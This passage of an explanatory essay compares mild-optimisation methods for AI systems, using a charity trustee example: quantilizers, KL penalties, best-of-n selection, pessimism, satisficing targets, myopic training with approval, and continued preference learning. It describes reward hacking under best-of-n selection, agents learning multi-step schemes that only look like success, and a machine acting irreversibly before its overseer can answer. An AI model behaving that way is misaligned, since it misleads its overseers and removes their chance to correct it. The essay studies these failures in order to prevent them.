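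Even with a perfect imitation, the quantilizer preserves her wisdom only in a limited sense. It takes only actions she would sometimes take, but it may take the worst of them more often than she would. It also gives up much of the benefit of search. In the earlier example of 400 applications with equally variable values and errors, the top-scoring application had an average true value of 2.10, while a random pick from the top tenth averaged about 1.24. If the errors were as mild as the example assumed, the trustee would be right to object to this loss.

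### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty on KL divergence than a quantilizer. The penalty limits the average of the logarithm of $P(a)/Q(a)$, while a quantilizer limits the ratio itself for every option. Because the penalty limits only an average, it can fail when scores have a heavy tail, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

An upper limit on the score prevents this. If all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, the tilted policy at inverse temperature $\beta$ multiplies no option's probability by more than $e^{\beta(M - m)}$, so any hidden harm grows by at most the same factor. This guarantee can be weak. For Gans's plans, whose scores range from 0.48 to 0.64, the best inverse temperature was about 28, which gives a factor of about 88, compared with 2 for the quantilizer that did better.

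Sampling a limited number of options is a simpler way to get a similar guarantee. In best-of-$n$, an option can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its reference probability. Best-of-$n$ therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. A large $n$ can still lead to worse choices. With Gans's plans, the best of four draws has an average true value of 0.844, but the best of 75 has only 0.51.

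*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two gentler versions of best-of-$n$. *Soft best-of-n* picks randomly among the $n$ candidates, favouring those with higher scores, so that one overrated candidate doesn't always win. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of candidates and picks the one with the highest score. This method comes provably close to the best possible trade-off between score and divergence, and the developer sets only the average number of candidates.

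*Best-of-N* selection has also caused trouble in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A second program, the verifier, scores the candidate actions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of its tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3 per cent. Soft selection among 75 candidates did about 8 to 9 points better at good settings, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection a modest mitigation.

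A penalty on divergence doesn't distinguish wise departures from foolish ones. If the trustee would be equally unlikely to consult a fourth adviser and to close the clinic, the machine receives the same penalty for either. The penalty therefore keeps the machine close to what she did, and any wisdom it preserves comes from the reference policy. If she misreads foreign budgets, the penalty also discourages the machine from correcting her mistake.

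### Counting doubt against an option

A more selective method penalises the options whose scores are least certain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea, known as *pessimism*, to best-of-$n$. Let $s(a)$ measure how uncertain the score of option $a$ is. The machine picks the option with the highest cautious score

$$L(a) = u(a) - \lambda\, s(a).$$

Suppose the cautious score never exceeds the true value $v$. For the chosen option $a^*$ and any other option $b$,

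$$v(a^*) \ge L(a^*) \ge L(b) = v(b) - \big[v(b) - L(b)\big].$$

The choice can therefore be worse than $b$ by at most the amount the cautious score underrates $b$. For a good, familiar option, that amount is small. So the machine does nearly as well as the best familiar option, however much the original function overrates unfamiliar ones.

The familiar clinic scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and the unfamiliar project scores 4 with an error variance of 3. If the machine subtracts one standard deviation of the error from each score, the clinic gets 2.5 and the project gets 2.27, so it picks the clinic. If it subtracts only half a standard deviation, the clinic gets 2.75 and the project gets 3.13, so it picks the project, even though the clinic's expected true value is higher.

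The harder the machine searches, the larger the margin must be. With normally distributed errors, a margin of one standard deviation is too small for about 16 per cent of options, and a search through a million applications will find the worst of those 160,000. To make it fairly likely that the cautious score is low enough for all million, the machine has to subtract more than five standard deviations, which will lead it to choose almost any familiar option over almost any new one.

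The machine also needs an estimate of where it is uncertain. This often comes from an *ensemble*, a set of functions fitted to the same record from different starting points. Where the functions disagree, the record does not settle the answer. Averaging an ensemble helped in one of McKinney and colleagues' grid tasks. But if the trustee misread foreign budgets in all sixty decisions, every function will reproduce the mistake and the ensemble will show no disagreement.

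Where the trustee would call someone to find out more, a pessimistic machine that can't do so just picks another charity. If the machine could call, it would have some reason to. A call that lowered the project's error variance from 3 to 0.25 and left its score at 4 would raise the cautious score from 2.27 to 3.5, and the machine would choose the project. A pessimistic machine that can't learn more repeats the trustee's past preferences for familiar causes and gives up the discoveries that a wider search was supposed to bring.

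### Aiming for enough

The trustee herself stopped looking once a division seemed right. Ben-Haim's lecture notes develop a method of this kind, in which the chooser first decides what result is good enough and then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve it. If errors have a typical size $s(a)$ and the required value is $v_c$, an option can tolerate an error of

$$\frac{u(a) - v_c}{s(a)}$$

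times that size. If the trustee needs a value of 2, the familiar clinic can tolerate an error of 2 standard deviations and the unfamiliar project only about 1.2, so she should fund the clinic. If she needs 2.8, the figures are 0.4 and 0.7, and the project becomes the safer choice. The two are level at about 2.6. The method needs no probabilities, but someone still has to judge the typical size of the errors.

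*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the idea to several criteria at once. The trustee might ask for 5,000 patients treated and 3,000 children taught, without saying how to trade one against the other. This suits values with no common scale because she can set a separate target for each. But a policy can meet a target *in expectation* and still carry large risks. For example, a machine that tosses a coin to choose between a plan that treats 10,000 patients and one that treats none meets the target of 5,000 patients in expectation.

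Targets can also weaken other people's reasons to cheat. In a comment on *when to use quantilization*, a reader imagines schools that tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. If pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If teachers only have to reach a pass mark, good teachers who care about their pupils can ignore the test, because they expect to pass anyway. Weak teachers will still teach to the test. Similarly, if the machine picked at random from all charities above a certain score, a good charity would gain little by padding its report.

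The machine could use drastic methods to meet even a modest target. For example, it could close the literacy programme to treat exactly 5,000 patients, unless another target prevents it. It also needs a way to choose among the plans that meet the targets, and the analyst could have it choose the one most like her usual plans. Meeting targets is closer to how she works than maximising is, and she would probably approve of many of the results. But she also knew when to aim higher, such as when a rare chance came up to buy land cheaply, and a machine with fixed targets would not take that chance.

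### Shorter plans instead of weaker ones

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that weakening optimisation across the board is worthwhile. Such methods are based on the idea that exploiting an error takes more optimisation than doing the task well. But the paper predicts a significant loss of performance, because a uniform limit restricts all of the machine's planning, including the useful part.

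The paper considers it more promising to limit how far ahead training rewards the machine for planning. In *myopic optimisation with approval*, an overseer judges each step when the machine takes it, and training ignores the step's later results. The machine then has no incentive to spend several steps setting up a result that only looks like a success. According to the paper, experiments in 2025 found that this method can prevent such multi-step schemes in language-model agents, including in a task where the agent writes the tests for a program before writing the program.

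Suppose the machine recommends a charity this year and next year's score depends on the charity's own report. With ordinary training, the machine could learn to pick charities that write flattering reports. With myopic training, it would learn only from what the trustee thinks of the grant today. It could still search hard for a good grant, but it would not learn long strategies whose value she can't see, and some of the best strategies may be like that. Plans could also still impress her on the day without being good.

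### Asking again

All these methods try to get better results from a utility function that was fixed before the machine started work. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the machine keep learning what people want. It can learn from the designer's reactions to what it does, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from the environment. They don't prove that this avoids catastrophe, and they call for research on when it does.

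Their simple case shows why it might help so much. The designer needed 2.33 million bits because she had to prepare for a million groups of outcomes, only one of which would be attainable. If she waits until the machine has identified that group, she can ignore the others. Suppose one attainable future in a hundred is good and she can recognise a good one. She then has an even chance of finding one among 69 drawn at random. The trustee already reads sixty applications, which would give her a 45 per cent chance.

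This only works if she can judge the futures correctly and the machine doesn't select them for how much they will impress her. The machine also has to wait for her answer, because if it first does something she can't undo, such as selling the clinic's land, her answer comes too late. It also has less reason to ask her as it learns to predict her answers, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

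Continued learning is slower and takes much of the trustee's time, but it lets the machine do things she has never done, provided she looks at them first. It also lets the machine's utility function change as her priorities change. If she visits the marshes and comes to care more about them, she can say so at the next review. A quantilizer or a KL penalty built on her old decisions would hold the machine to the priorities she had before the visit.
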